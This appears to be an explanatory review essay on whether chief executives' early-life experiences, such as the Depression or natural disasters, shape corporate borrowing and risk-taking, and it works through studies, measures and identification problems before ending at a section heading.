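# Executives' formative life experiences and corporate risk-taking

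## What the research claims and how corporate risk is measured

Researchers in corporate finance and management studies examine whether what chief executives lived through when young, such as a depression, flood, famine or war, still affects how much their companies borrow, invest and save decades later. The central claim is that some of the differences between otherwise similar companies come from their chief executives' life histories.

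Two imaginary makers of industrial pumps are equal in size and profit and have the same kind of factories. One has a chief executive who grew up in comfort, and the other has a chief executive who grew up in a town where the bank failed and her parents lost their savings. His company borrows $40 of every $100 of its financing, while hers borrows $25 and keeps more cash in reserve. Researchers in this field think the bank failure may be part of the reason for the difference, which a textbook account would explain by taxes or by the assets each company can offer as security.

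Researchers do not all expect hardship to make executives cautious. In *Overconfidence and Early-life Experiences* (2011), Malmendier, Tate and Yan associated growing up during the Depression with a reluctance to borrow, and military service with heavier borrowing. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving* (2017), Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau reported that whether executives who experienced disasters as children took more or less risk depended on how deadly the disasters were.

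### Where the idea came from

For a long time, corporate finance rarely explained differences between companies by who their managers were. According to Bertrand and Schoar's *Managing with Style* (2003), many economists treated top managers as interchangeable. Others accepted that managers might pursue their own interests, but attributed these differences to how well each board controlled its managers.

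In a 1990 study of restructuring at the food company General Mills, Gordon Donaldson wrote that corporate leaders who had been young adults in the 1930s were "profoundly affected by the collapse of the capital markets". He thought it had left them sceptical of outside funding and instinctively drawn to self-sufficiency. His observation was about a generation, and he had no comparison group to test it against.

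Bertrand and Schoar supplied a method in 2003 by following about 500 executives who moved between large American companies. They found that company policies tended to shift with the executives, as if each had a personal style. They also found that chief executives born earlier ran their companies more conservatively, but left open why. In a footnote, they wrote that they would have liked data on family background, past careers and personal psychology but could not get them.

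After 2010, other researchers looked for that kind of data. Malmendier and her co-authors used birth years and military records. Schoar and Zuo studied how chief executives' careers began. Others examined marriages, political affiliations and pilot's licences. The Economist's *How childhood affects the way your boss behaves at work* describes a 2023 paper, also co-written by Rau, on chief executives born near contaminated industrial sites. The magazine advises against choosing job candidates by their formative years, since individuals often don't fit the trend. That seems right, because the findings are averages over hundreds of people.

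### Four links

The story of the two pump makers is true only if four claims hold, and each needs its own evidence.

For the claim to hold, the executive must have experienced the event, but researchers rarely know what a particular child went through. Malmendier and colleagues count a chief executive as a "Depression baby" if he or she was born between 1920 and 1929, although some of those families kept their income throughout the 1930s. Bernile and colleagues use the county and year of birth of 1,508 American chief executives to infer which natural disasters each lived near between the ages of 5 and 15, but some of the families will have moved. Mistakes like these usually make a real effect look smaller than it is if they are random, but they would be more worrying if they followed a pattern. The sections on depressions and recessions, on natural disasters and famine, and on military service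 explain how researchers established exposure in each case.

The event also has to have changed the person permanently, which management scholars call imprinting. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik's 2013 review, *Imprinting*, defines it by three features. During a limited sensitive period, a person or organisation is unusually open to influence. In that period they take on characteristics that reflect their surroundings. These characteristics are the imprint, and they persist even after the surroundings have changed a great deal. The word brings to mind ducklings following their mother, but Tilcsik, in *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?*, stresses the sensitive period more than the following. Persistence separates imprinting from a sensible response to current conditions. A manager who hoards cash during a recession is responding to the recession, whereas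 one who still hoards it thirty years later, in a boom, may carry an imprint. Whether people really change in this way is the subject of "Why an early experience might still matter decades later".

The person must also have become chief executive without being selected for the trait in question. Selection could affect both who becomes a chief executive at all and which company hires them. In the sample of Bernile and colleagues, 66.8% of chief executives had a fatal disaster in their home county during the relevant ten years of childhood, against 67.9% of the American population over a typical ten-year period. Living through a disaster therefore does not seem to have changed the odds of becoming a chief executive, though it remains possible that only the bolder of the exposed children did so. This comparison does not address which company hires them. A board that has already decided to pay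 down debt may look for a cautious person to do it, so a cautious boss and a low-debt policy arrive together even though the board chose the policy. The section "Whether the company changes because of the person" discusses this problem, known as matching.

Finally, the executive must have had the power to change company policy. Chief financial officers design most financing plans, and boards and lenders also influence them. Malmendier and colleagues had no personal data on the financial officers, and they acknowledge that cautious chief executives may work alongside cautious financial officers who make the actual decisions. They consider this less likely because a chief executive can call off a share offering at the last moment. The evidence on this link is also in "Whether the company changes because of the person".

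The same four links are relevant to AI company leaders' early contact with people worried about AI risk, which two later sections examine.

### The measures

Researchers cannot observe a company's appetite for risk directly, so they look at a handful of quantities in its accounts and its share price.

Leverage is the share of a company's financing that comes from debt. If a company owes $40 million and its accounts record its owners' stake as $60 million, its book leverage is 40 divided by 100, or 40%. If the stock market values the same stake at $160 million, its market leverage is 40 divided by 200, or 20%. A rising share price lowers market leverage even if the company repays no debt. Higher leverage means more risk because interest is due in bad years as well as good ones. Book leverage averaged 35% in the companies that Bertrand and Schoar studied and 25.4% in the sample of Bernile and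 colleagues, where it varied widely between companies.

Lower cash holdings indicate more risk, because the company has less to fall back on. Bernile and colleagues divide cash by total assets, so a company with $12 million of cash and $100 million of assets has a cash ratio of 12%. Bertrand and Schoar divide by the value of property, plant and equipment instead. If that is $48 million, the same company's ratio is 25%. Percentages from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

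Bertrand and Schoar measure capital spending, the money a company spends on buildings and machinery, as a percentage of the buildings and machinery it already had at the start of the year. A company that starts with $48 million of these and spends $12 million has a ratio of 25%. This is a rather crude measure of risk because it counts replacing a worn-out lathe as well as building a factory for an untried product. Research and development (R&D) spending is more clearly risky, since much of it fails. It can be measured as a percentage of assets, so a company with $100 million of assets that spends $5 million a year on R&D has a ratio of 5%.

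Researchers mostly measure acquisitions by counting deals. A company that buys three others in four years makes 0.75 acquisitions a year, close to the average of 0.77 in Bertrand and Schoar's sample. Some researchers also record whether the target was in an unrelated business, or whether the buyer paid with its own shares, which preserves its cash and borrowing capacity.

Unlike the other measures, which reflect decisions, share-price volatility is a result. It is the typical distance of a share's returns from their average, measured as the standard deviation. Suppose one share alternately rises and falls by 2% a month over four months, and another does the same by 10%. Both have an average monthly return of zero, but the first has a volatility of 2% and the second 10%. Researchers often separate market-wide movements in a share's price from those specific to the company. If the market falls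 by 3% and a share that normally moves in step with it falls by 8%, the extra 5 percentage points are specific to the company.

### Why more risk is not always worse for shareholders

Two companies with $100 million of assets each illustrate the effect of leverage. One has no debt. The other has borrowed half its money at 5%, so it owes $2.5 million of interest a year. In a good year, the assets of each company earn $12 million. Shareholders of the debt-free company make 12% on their $100 million, while shareholders of the indebted one keep $9.5 million on a stake of $50 million, or 19%. In a bad year, the assets earn only $1 million, and the returns are 1% for the debt-free company and minus 3% for the indebted one. If good and bad years are equally common, the indebted company's shareholders are compensated for these wider swings with an average return of 8%, against 6.5% for the debt-free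 company.

Companies also have a tax reason to borrow, because they can usually deduct interest from taxable profit. At a tax rate of 21%, each $1 million of interest saves $210,000 in tax. The saving per extra dollar shrinks once a company owes so much interest that it may not earn enough profit to deduct it all. The finance scholar John Graham defined a ratio called the "kink", which is the amount of interest at which this saving starts to shrink, divided by the interest the company actually pays. A company that pays $2 million in interest, and could pay $6 million before the saving per extra dollar shrank, has a kink of 3. Unless financial distress would be unusually costly for it, it could gain by borrowing more. Malmendier and colleagues use the kink to judge whether chief executives who grew up during the Depression borrowed too little.

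Shareholders can spread their money across a hundred companies, so one failure hardly matters to them, but a chief executive's salary, reputation and often much of their wealth depend on a single company. This gives executives a reason to take less risk than shareholders would like. Boards try to correct for this by paying them in shares and options. Malmendier and colleagues argue that these incentives will be miscalibrated if boards ignore the caution or aggressiveness that comes from an executive's past.

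Risk can also be wasteful. Debt can bankrupt a company, and an ambitious acquisition can turn out badly. According to The Economist, the chief executives born near contaminated sites took more risks than their peers, and those risks tended not to pay off. So a finding that some group of chief executives borrows more, or less, does not show whether shareholders gained.

### Separating the person from the company

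Suppose a researcher has collected the leverage of three companies under different bosses, each of whom served equally long:

| Company | Under a boss with a hard childhood | Under a boss without one |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | 36% | 40% |
| Retailer | 12% | 15% |
| Software company | 5% | never had one |

Averaging each column gives about 18% for the bosses with hard childhoods and 27.5% for the others, a gap of nearly ten points. Most of that gap arises because the software company, which hardly borrows whoever runs it, has only had bosses with hard childhoods. Firm fixed effects correct for this by comparing each company only with itself. The pump maker borrowed 4 points less under the boss with the hard childhood and the retailer 3 points less, so the estimated gap is 3.5 points. The software company drops out because it has had no other type of boss to compare.

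Corporate borrowing also changes over time. Graham et al. (2015) found that the combined leverage of unregulated American companies rose from 11% in 1945 to 35% in 1970 and peaked at 47% in 1992. A company that replaced a boss from the 1940s with one from the 1970s would probably have borrowed more afterwards, regardless of their childhoods. Researchers therefore also adjust for the year, comparing the change in a company's borrowing with the change at other companies over the same period.

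These adjustments cannot remove the effect of other changes inside the company that happen at the same time as the change of boss. If the pump maker's board decided to cut debt and hired a boss to do it, the 4-point drop would look the same. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that there is "no such thing as a random allocation of top executives to firms", and they claim only that policies change with the people in charge, not that the people cause the change.

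To identify causes, researchers look for exogenous variation, meaning differences that arise for reasons unrelated to the outcome they are studying. They cannot randomly assign life experiences the way a drug trial assigns treatments, but historical events sometimes come close. A link between volunteering for the army and heavy borrowing would prove little, because volunteers may have been bold to begin with. A wartime draft, however, takes timid people too. Similarly, children do not choose when a tornado strikes. Because some counties get more tornadoes than others, Bernile and colleagues adjust for each birth county's average death rate from disasters between 1900 and 2010, as well as for state and year of birth, which leaves differences in exposure that are mostly due to chance.

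Chance exposure to an event in childhood helps researchers judge whether the experience changed the person, but not why a particular board hired that person decades later. For that, they need changes of chief executive at moments the board did not choose, such as after a sudden death. Such events are rare, and Bernile and colleagues had only a small set of changes whose timing was outside the board's control. Company policies shifted in line with the new chief executive's childhood exposure, but the researchers accept that boards may have picked that person because they wanted a swift change of course.

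## Why an early experience might still matter decades later

Even if chance determines which children live through a flood or a bank failure, researchers still need to explain how the experience could affect an executive's borrowing forty years later. It might have changed how likely the person thinks disasters are, or how much they dislike risk. It might also have left them with a rule, such as never owing money, or convinced them that they can cope with a crisis. These explanations differ on how long the effect should last and which decisions it should influence, so researchers can, in principle, tell them apart.

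### Four explanations for one decision

Suppose a pump maker's chief executive saw her parents lose their savings. A lender offers her company money for a new factory, which would add $10 million to profit in a year when credit is easy and cost the company $30 million in a year when credit dries up. If credit actually dries up one year in ten, the factory earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30, or $6 million a year. Most executives would accept the loan, but she refuses it.

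She may have the odds wrong. If she expects credit to dry up three years in ten, she calculates 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, an expected loss of $2 million a year, so refusing makes sense given what she believes. Such mistaken beliefs should make her wary of lenders but not of risk in general, and a long run of easy credit should slowly correct them.

She may instead know the odds but mind losses more than other people do. If she weights each dollar lost four times as heavily as a dollar gained, the same factory scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 × 4, or minus 3. Economists call this a difference in preferences. Good news about lenders would not change it. It should affect all her decisions about risk, from acquisitions to her own pension, and even a bet on a coin toss, where nobody disputes the odds.

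An executive may avoid debt without doing any calculation, because her parents taught her that sensible people do not owe money. A norm or habit like this applies to particular acts, so she might refuse every loan and still spend the company's cash on a risky new product. She could also pass the rule on to a younger colleague who never saw a bank fail.

Confidence from having coped would have the opposite effect. If her family took in lodgers, paid its bills and recovered, she may have concluded that crises are survivable, and she may accept loans that others refuse. Malmendier and colleagues make a version of this argument about combat, drawing on the sociologist Glen Elder, which is relevant to the section on military service. If this is right, the outcome matters as much as the event, because a child whose family never recovered would not gain that confidence.

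Outsiders see only the refused loan, and either misjudging the odds or strongly disliking losses would explain it. Malmendier (2021), in *Experience Effects in Finance*, notes that economists can often translate beliefs into preferences and vice versa, and that different mixtures of the two can produce the same market prices. To separate them, a researcher has to ask people what they expect or offer them bets with known odds. Malmendier starts from beliefs because almost every study of these effects includes direct evidence that experience shifted them, but she does not rule out that preferences change too.

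### Households and the returns they lived through

The best-known test, Malmendier and Nagel's *Depression Babies* (2011), studies ordinary American households rather than executives. Among Americans who were teenagers or young adults during the Depression, 13% owned stocks, less than half the share in later cohorts. The gap may reflect the Depression, but studying a single event cannot separate its effect from everything else that generation shared. Malmendier and Nagel therefore used the whole history of returns that each person had lived through, including good years.

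They took national surveys of household finances from the 1960s to 2007. For each household, they collected the inflation-adjusted return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in every year since the head of the household was born. They then averaged those returns, giving the year that lay k years in the past this weight:

(age − k)^λ ÷ [1^λ + 2^λ + … + (age − 1)^λ]

The bottom of the fraction only makes the weights add up to 100%. The number λ (lambda) sets how quickly the weights decline for years further in the past. With λ = 0, every year of life counts the same. With λ = 1, the weights fall in a straight line from last year back to birth, and with larger values the distant years count for even less. A negative λ would make the earliest years count most, as a strong form of imprinting would. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ together with the strength of the effect, and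 found that a value of 1.3 best explained who owned stocks.

A household at the 90th percentile of lifetime stock-market returns was 10.2 percentage points more likely to own stocks than one at the 10th percentile, in a sample where 34.2% owned any. Households with higher lifetime returns also put more of their liquid assets into stocks if they owned some, and described themselves as more willing to take financial risks. Self-described willingness to take risks gave almost the same λ, 1.4, although it came from a survey question rather than from holdings.

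Age alone cannot explain the link between the returns people have lived through and their willingness to own stocks. In the 1960s, older Americans remembered the Depression while the young had known mostly good years, and the old were less inclined to own stocks, relative to the young, than they were later. After the poor returns of the 1970s, the comparison shifted the other way because the young had seen little else. If people simply became more cautious with age, the gap would not shift with the returns each generation had experienced. Malmendier and Nagel also adjusted for survey year, income and wealth.

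Malmendier and Nagel found that people's experience of stock returns predicted whether they owned stocks, and their experience of bond returns predicted whether they owned bonds, with no detectable spillover between the two. Malmendier calls this domain specificity. If the cause were lost wealth, bad returns in either market should put people off both stocks and bonds, because poorer people are less able to bear losses. The pattern fits changed beliefs about a particular market much better than a general change in the taste for risk.

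Surveys of investors between 1998 and 2007 support the same reading. People expected the stock market to return 0.5 to 0.6 points more over the following year for each extra percentage point in the return they had experienced over their lives. Households with a college degree responded about as strongly as those without. Professional expertise does not seem to remove the effect either, which matters because one might expect chief executives to know better. Malmendier reports that members of the committee that sets American interest rates tilt their inflation forecasts towards the inflation they have lived through.

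Researchers still use the beliefs explanation. Nagel (2026), in *Experiences, Expectations, and Asset Prices*, describes people who update their views much as a statistician would, except that they give too much weight to data from their own lifetimes.

It is unclear whether the lasting effect comes from the experience itself or only from financial damage that surveys miss. Finland's depression in the early 1990s allowed a cleaner test because it hit some groups of workers far harder than others, for reasons they had not chosen. Knüpfer, Rantapuska and Sarvimäki (2017), in *Formative Experiences and Portfolio Choice*, found that the harder-hit workers were less likely to hold risky investments afterwards, even when their own income, employment and wealth had not suffered. People whose neighbours or relatives had fared badly also avoided risky investments. Lost money is unlikely to explain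 this, which suggests that beliefs or norms spread between people. However, the study covers adults who were already working, so it cannot show how a depression affects children.

### How little childhood counts in the formula

When λ = 1, the denominator is 1 + 2 + … + (age − 1), which is 1,770 for a 60-year-old. Last year then has a weight of 59 ÷ 1,770, or 3.3%, and the year in which the person was 10 has a weight of 10 ÷ 1,770, or 0.56%. At any age, last year's weight is 2 divided by the person's age.

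| Age now | Weight on last year | Weight on the year the person was 10 | Weight on ages 5 to 15 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 5.3% | 58% |
| 30 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 25% |
| 45 | 4.4% | 1.0% | 11% |
| 60 | 3.3% | 0.56% | 6.2% |

By the age at which many people run large companies, childhood experience has lost most of its weight. For a chief executive born in 1925, who turned 60 in 1985, the whole of the 1930s would make up 5.4% of what he or she had learned about markets if λ were 1. The estimated λ is a little above 1, which makes the share smaller. At λ = 1.3, ages 5 to 15 together make up about 4.3% at age 60.

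Malmendier and Nagel use the 2008 crash to illustrate these weights. The S&P 500 returned about minus 36% that year after inflation, roughly 44 points below its long-run average of 8.2%. For a 30-year-old, 2008 has a weight of 6.7%, so the shortfall lowers their lifetime average by about 3 points. Malmendier and Nagel estimate that this makes people of that age about 6 percentage points less likely to own stocks. Both effects are half as large for a 60-year-old. As the 30-year-old ages, the weight on 2008 falls to 3.8% at 40 and 1.7% at 60, and they conclude that most of the effect has gone after thirty years.

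By the same arithmetic, childhood returns have little effect decades later. Suppose stocks returned 20 percentage points less than usual every year between a person's fifth and fifteenth birthdays, a far longer slump than 2008. At 60, this would lower the person's lifetime average by 6.2% of 20 points, or 1.2 points, and the chance of owning stocks by about 2.5 percentage points. One crash in the previous year would have a slightly larger effect.

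If changed beliefs of this kind were the only explanation, chief executives should respond mainly to the last decade or two and very little to childhood. A strong childhood effect in 60-year-old executives would need some other explanation, such as a lasting change in the taste for risk, a family rule about debt, or confidence. Domain specificity is another reason to doubt that beliefs explain such an effect. If a bad stock market does not put people off bonds, it is hard to see why a childhood tornado should change anyone's beliefs about corporate borrowing.

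Malmendier and Nagel tested whether households give extra weight to experiences in youth, as imprinting theory's idea of a sensitive period would suggest. Weights with humps, U-shapes and sudden steps fitted the households' choices no better than the smooth curve. Malmendier cautions that these surveys questioned different households each time, and that following the same people for decades might reveal more detail.

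There are two further reasons not to dismiss childhood. Few ten-year-olds own shares, and a child in 1932 would have experienced the Depression through a father's unemployment or smaller meals rather than through stock prices. A low weight on childhood stock returns therefore does not imply a low weight on childhood hardship, which Malmendier and Nagel did not measure. Beliefs may also last longer than the formula predicts if they stop people from gathering new evidence. Malmendier raises this as an open question about people who leave the stock market after a bad experience and so experience its recovery less closely than those who stayed. A chief executive who never borrows is in a similar position, because she never learns that most loans end without trouble.

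### Memories that come back

In the formula, the past also fades at a steady rate, but remembering doesn't feel that way to most people. Someone can go years without thinking of an experience, then suddenly remember it when they encounter something similar.

Malmendier offers a biological account of why experiences last. Frequently used nerve cells develop stronger connections, and unused ones eventually lose theirs. At birth, a nerve cell in the cerebral cortex has an estimated 2,500 connections, which rise to perhaps 15,000 by the age of three and fall by about half before adulthood. Malmendier stresses that the brain keeps reorganising itself throughout life, not only in an early sensitive period, so her account explains both why recent events weigh most and why old ones persist. She concedes that linking molecular evidence to people's financial choices is "necessarily daring", and nobody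 can yet trace a particular refusal to borrow to a particular change in the brain.

Research on memory is more useful for studying chief executives because it helps predict when an old experience should matter. In a 2019 model by Wachter and Kahana, which Malmendier describes, people store events together with the circumstances around them, and similar circumstances later bring the events back to mind. The pump maker's boss might run her company like anyone else in ordinary years and think of her parents' bank only when banks are in trouble again. A childhood event could then have a small effect on average but a large one in a crisis. Researchers could test whether the gap in risk-taking between bosses with and without such a childhood widens when credit tightens.

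Some recent evidence supports the idea that memories need a cue. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, prompted people in a Dutch survey to think of particular experiences before asking for their views of the economy. The prompts shifted people's expectations, and the size and direction of the shift depended on how closely the recalled experience resembled different states of the economy. Christoffersen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used repeated surveys of finance professionals and experiments on investment choices, and likewise report that the effect of past experience depends on context. Experiments like these are good at establishing cause because the researcher controls the prompt, but they are much less informative about persistence, since a view shifted by a survey question may shift back within days.

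### Why severity could reverse the effect

Fear could explain why Bernile and colleagues found that the direction of a disaster's effect on risk-taking varied with its deadliness, whereas the explanations so far have implied only that a worse experience has a bigger effect. A child who shelters from several hurricanes and finds only a few broken fences each time may stop fearing storms, and perhaps danger in general, while one who finds neighbours dead may be more fearful for life. Mild exposure would then reduce fear and severe exposure increase it, so risk-taking would first rise with the severity of a disaster and then fall. The section on natural disasters and famine covers their test of this on chief executives.

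Ordinary learning can produce a reversal without involving fear, because the same number of disasters can teach opposite lessons. Suppose a girl starts out thinking that half of all storms are ruinous, as if she had already seen one ruinous storm and one harmless one. If she then lives through three harmless storms, her record is one ruinous storm in five, and her estimate falls to 20%. If the three storms are ruinous instead, her record is four in five, and her estimate rises to 80%. But these lessons are about storms, and if they behave like beliefs about stock returns, they should fade and not affect her judgment of other risks. Dulled fear could plausibly spread to decisions about borrowing, so Bernile and colleagues need something like it for their argument about companies.

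If the hypothesis is right, researchers should also study mild and severe exposure separately. If 100 executives with mild exposure borrow 3 percentage points more than they otherwise would, and 100 with severe exposure borrow 3 points less, a study that compares all 200 with everyone else will find no effect of childhood disaster. But a hypothesis that allows effects in both directions is easy to fit to almost any result, so researchers have to set the line between mild and severe before they look at the companies, or show that moving it makes little difference.

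Evidence from adults gives the idea some support, but doesn't quite fit Bernile and colleagues' account. Shupp and colleagues (2017) gave tornado survivors a task in which they chose between safer and riskier options. Those who had been injured chose more cautiously, while those who had lost a friend or neighbour chose less cautiously. Losing a friend is hardly a mild experience, so the effect may depend on whether the person was hurt rather than on how terrible the event was. The study also tested people who experienced the tornado as adults, so it doesn't show whether a childhood experience affects risk-taking decades later.

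Researchers often explain effects that last from childhood through post-traumatic growth, the positive change that some people undergo as they struggle with a terrible event. In *CEO early-life disaster experience and corporate social performance*, O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and Fan (2021) argue that trauma forces people to go over what happened and reconsider their goals and values, which makes them better at managing their emotions. They also come to value relationships more, because they remember depending on others. O'Sullivan and colleagues infer that chief executives who lived through disasters as children will avoid corporate conduct that harms other people. This differs from the prediction that such executives will be bold with debt, though both assume that hardship can strengthen a person.

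The evidence cited to show that growth after trauma lasts includes studies of Holocaust child survivors whose average age was 68, former German child soldiers whose average age was 78, and people who had lived through the bombing of Dresden 52 years earlier. This evidence is weaker than the long time spans suggest. Researchers who first meet survivors in old age cannot know what they were like before the war, and the samples leave out everyone who died early or did not want to talk about it. Survivors may also want to believe that some good came of their suffering, and their answers to a questionnaire about growth will reflect that wish as well as any real change.

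Brain scans do not depend on survivors' own accounts, but they leave a similar gap. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite one study in which part of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people respond to stress, was thicker in trauma survivors than in a comparison group. The difference could have existed before the trauma and helped the survivors get through it. In another study they cite, the same region grew in Japanese students who reported personal growth after the 2011 earthquake. Those students were still young, so the scans cannot show whether the change will last until they are old enough to run a company.

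## Depressions and recessions

Most executives who were children in the 1930s have finished their careers, so researchers can study how they ran their companies. Company records also go back far enough to study executives who were already in charge when the Depression began.

### Presidents who ran companies through the Depression

Economists long suspected that managers who saw debt harm companies in the 1930s avoided borrowing for decades afterwards. The usual example was Sewell Avery, who ran the retailer Montgomery Ward. He feared another depression, so he kept the company free of debt and was still hoarding cash in the 1950s, while its rival Sears moved into the new suburbs.

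In *Corporate Survival and Managerial Experiences During the Great Depression*, Graham and Narasimhan (2004) knew of no systematic evidence for this story, so they copied figures by hand from Moody's investment manuals for 446 industrial companies that were listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 1928. They followed the companies to 1938 and looked up their debt in 1948.

The managers had good reason to fear debt. By 1938, 103 of the companies had gone bankrupt, been liquidated or collapsed in a similar way. An otherwise average company had a 23% chance of collapse if its debt was about 11% of its assets in 1928, and a 37% chance if its debt was 24%. Debt also slowed the recovery. Among the quarter of companies with the lowest market value relative to book value, the ratio of market value to assets rose by 55% between 1928 and 1938 for those with little debt, but by only 13% for those with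 the most.

Average debt fell from 11.7% of assets in 1928 to 8.1% in 1938, and had recovered only to 9.7% by 1948, when the economy was much healthier. Managers' fear could explain this, but so could banks lending less or charging more. Graham and Narasimhan therefore looked at which companies changed their borrowing between 1938 and 1948. If managers learned from first-hand suffering, the companies that debt had hurt most should have borrowed most cautiously. Companies that had borrowed heavily in 1928 did cut their debt in the 1940s, but fast-growing companies, whose value had suffered little from debt itself, cut theirs about as much as the others. Thirty companies that had collapsed and reorganised reduced their debt further, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis.

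To study the effect of individual presidents, Graham and Narasimhan looked at 190 companies whose president retired or otherwise left between 1938 and 1948. Debt at these companies rose by about 3 percentage points of assets compared with companies that kept their president, a large change given that the average in 1938 was 8%. Debt did not rise similarly when the chairman of the board changed.

Graham and Narasimhan conclude that a president's experience of the Depression seems to have stopped affecting the company when he left. The evidence is indirect. They had no information about the presidents' own lives, and the successors had lived through the Depression too. Debt rose about as much when the new president had been an officer of the same company during the 1930s as when he came from outside. If watching a company struggle were enough to make a man cautious, the promoted officers should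 have been cautious as well. Perhaps only the person who had to face the creditors became cautious. A simpler possibility is that some boards wanted to expand after the war and waited for, or arranged, the old president's retirement. The rise in debt after presidents left makes it likely that some of the caution was particular to those men, but it is much weaker evidence that the Depression caused it.

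These presidents were also adults in the 1930s and could have lost their careers and companies. Researchers could not learn whether the Depression affected children in the same way until those children were old enough to be chief executives.

### Children of the Depression as chief executives

Malmendier and colleagues studied 477 large listed American companies between 1980 and 1994, each of which had appeared at least four times on *Forbes* magazine's lists of the largest companies. They excluded banks and utilities, and many other companies lacked data needed for the test, which left 343 chief executives at about 190 companies. Of these executives, 132 were born between 1920 and 1929.

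Those birth years are a slightly odd choice. Gordon Donaldson had written about people who were young adults in the 1930s, and Malmendier and colleagues' hypothesis also refers to early adulthood. But nobody in their Depression group turned 20 before 1940, and the youngest were toddlers when the banks failed. The comparison group is also a problem, since a chief executive born in 1931 counts as unexposed despite spending much of his childhood in the same depressed economy. If the Depression did make children cautious, counting such people as unexposed probably hides part of the effect.

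Their measure of caution was Graham's kink, which runs from 0 to 8. A value above 1 suggests the company could have saved more tax by borrowing more. The sample average was 3.93, so most of these companies were cautious regardless of who ran them.

Companies run by Depression babies had a kink about 0.90 higher than other companies before any adjustment. After adjusting for the chief executive's age and time in the job, the industry and many company characteristics, Malmendier and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.51, or 13% of the average kink.

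A company with an average kink that pays $10 million a year in interest could pay $39.3 million before the tax saving began to shrink. If its kink were 0.51 higher and nothing else changed, it would pay $8.86 million in interest. At a tax rate of 21%, paying $1.14 million less interest would raise its tax bill by about $240,000 a year. Shareholders of a company that large would hardly notice, although they might care more if the same caution led it to turn down good investments.

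The kink also rises when a company becomes more profitable, even if its debt stays the same, because it has more profit from which to deduct interest. Malmendier and colleagues adjust for profits, but when they looked at leverage instead of the kink, they found no significant relation with being a Depression baby. They had made no prediction about leverage and mention the result only in a footnote. It matters here because most people who say that a cautious boss borrows less are thinking of leverage. The two imaginary pump makers had leverage of 25% and 40%, a far larger gap than this study supports.

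Malmendier and colleagues found that Depression babies were reluctant to sell shares as well as to borrow. When their companies raised money in the public markets, they were less likely than others to do so by selling shares. Among Depression babies, those who borrowed most relative to the tax benefit (a kink of 1 or less) sold more shares than they bought back each year, by about 1% of the company's assets. Those who borrowed least (a kink above 7) bought back more than they sold, also by about 1% of assets. The researchers interpret this as a preference for self-sufficiency.

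That interpretation is plausible, but the comparison among Depression babies is weak evidence for it, because a profitable company with plenty of cash has little need to borrow and can afford to buy back its shares whoever runs it. Only the difference between the two extreme groups came close to statistical significance.

Overconfidence could also explain the caution, because a chief executive who thinks investors undervalue the company will see both loans and new shares as too expensive. Malmendier and colleagues classed chief executives as overconfident if they held their own stock options long after it made sense to cash them in, and a higher share of this group than average were Depression babies. When the researchers included both traits in one analysis, the Depression gap hardly changed, at 0.48, so the two effects seem to be separate.

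They also looked for signs of caution outside the accounts by counting how often the business press called each chief executive "cautious", "frugal", "conservative" or something similar. The press used these words slightly more often for Depression babies, but the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for age and the amount of coverage.

### Age, year and generation

A chief executive who was 60 in 1985 was born in 1925. He may have been cautious because of his age, conditions in 1985, or his childhood in the Depression. These explanations are hard to separate because age always equals the calendar year minus the birth year.

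| Year | Ages of chief executives born 1920–1929 | Birth year of a 60-year-old | Depression baby? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 51–60 | 1920 | Yes |
| 1985 | 56–65 | 1925 | Yes |
| 1989 | 60–69 | 1929 | Yes |
| 1990 | 61–70 | 1930 | No |
| 1994 | 65–74 | 1934 | No |

Malmendier and colleagues adjust for age, so in effect they compare people of the same age. As the table shows, every 60-year-old was a Depression baby until 1989, and none was afterwards. Comparing 60-year-olds with and without a Depression childhood therefore means comparing the 1980s with the early 1990s, and much else changed between those years. American companies' leverage was rising towards its 1992 peak, according to the long-run figures by Graham and his co-authors. If companies generally borrowed less in the early 1980s, when more of the bosses were Depression babies, those bosses would look cautious even if their childhoods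 had no effect on them. The analysis of the kink adjusts for age, but the published results list no adjustment for calendar year. Changes in tax rules and profits over the same period could have pushed the estimate in either direction.

Adjusting for the year as well would help, but it can't solve the problem completely. Suppose a company's debt depends on all three in a straight line:

debt = a × age + b × year + c × birth year

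Because birth year equals year minus age, this is the same as:

debt = (a − c) × age + (b + c) × year

If people born one year later borrowed 0.1 percentage points more, and age and calendar year had no effect, the data would look exactly as if people borrowed 0.1 points less with each year of age while all companies borrowed 0.1 points more with each calendar year. No amount of extra data could show which description is right.

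The Depression-baby measure avoids this problem in part because it is a yes-or-no category. Researchers can test whether people born in the 1920s depart from the trend across earlier and later birth years. But anyone born before 1920 was already past 60 in 1980, and most had presumably retired well before 1994, so the trend would rest almost entirely on people born after the 1920s. Malmendier and Nagel had an advantage in studying households, because stock returns rose and fell over many decades and each generation experienced different returns.

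Later data can't settle the matter because few Depression babies were still chief executives. When Malmendier and colleagues extended their records of chief executives to 2007, only 3% of the yearly observations from 1992 onwards involved a Depression baby.

### The weaker result inside companies

Firm fixed effects would have biased the estimates from Malmendier and colleagues' main statistical method, so they switched to a cruder test that compared each company with itself but measured only whether its kink was above 1. This discards a lot of information, such as a drop in kink from 6 under a Depression baby to 3 under the next CEO.

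The Depression result was less robust in this test. The researchers suggest that boards may find it easier to match a chief executive to the company by generation than by a hidden trait such as overconfidence, since they know each candidate's birth year. If boards that dislike debt prefer older, thriftier candidates, Depression babies will gather at companies that already borrow little. Debt will then differ a lot between companies but change little within each one.

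This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that part of the 0.51 gap reflects what boards wanted before the chief executive arrived, and that they treated a Depression childhood partly as a sign of caution. Boards would also probably judge a candidate by his record rather than his date of birth.

The lack of statistical significance may be partly due to the crude test. Overconfident chief executives had more than twice the odds of a kink above 1 in the same test, but that estimate wasn't statistically significant either. The sample also averaged fewer than two chief executives per company, and a Depression baby's successor was usually younger and always in charge in later years. So even the comparison within companies doesn't fully separate the effect of growing up in the Depression from the effects of age and time.

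The Depression-baby result shows that companies with chief executives born in the 1920s used moderately less debt than the tax rules would have justified, but it is only suggestive evidence that a childhood in the Depression was the reason.

### Starting work in a recession

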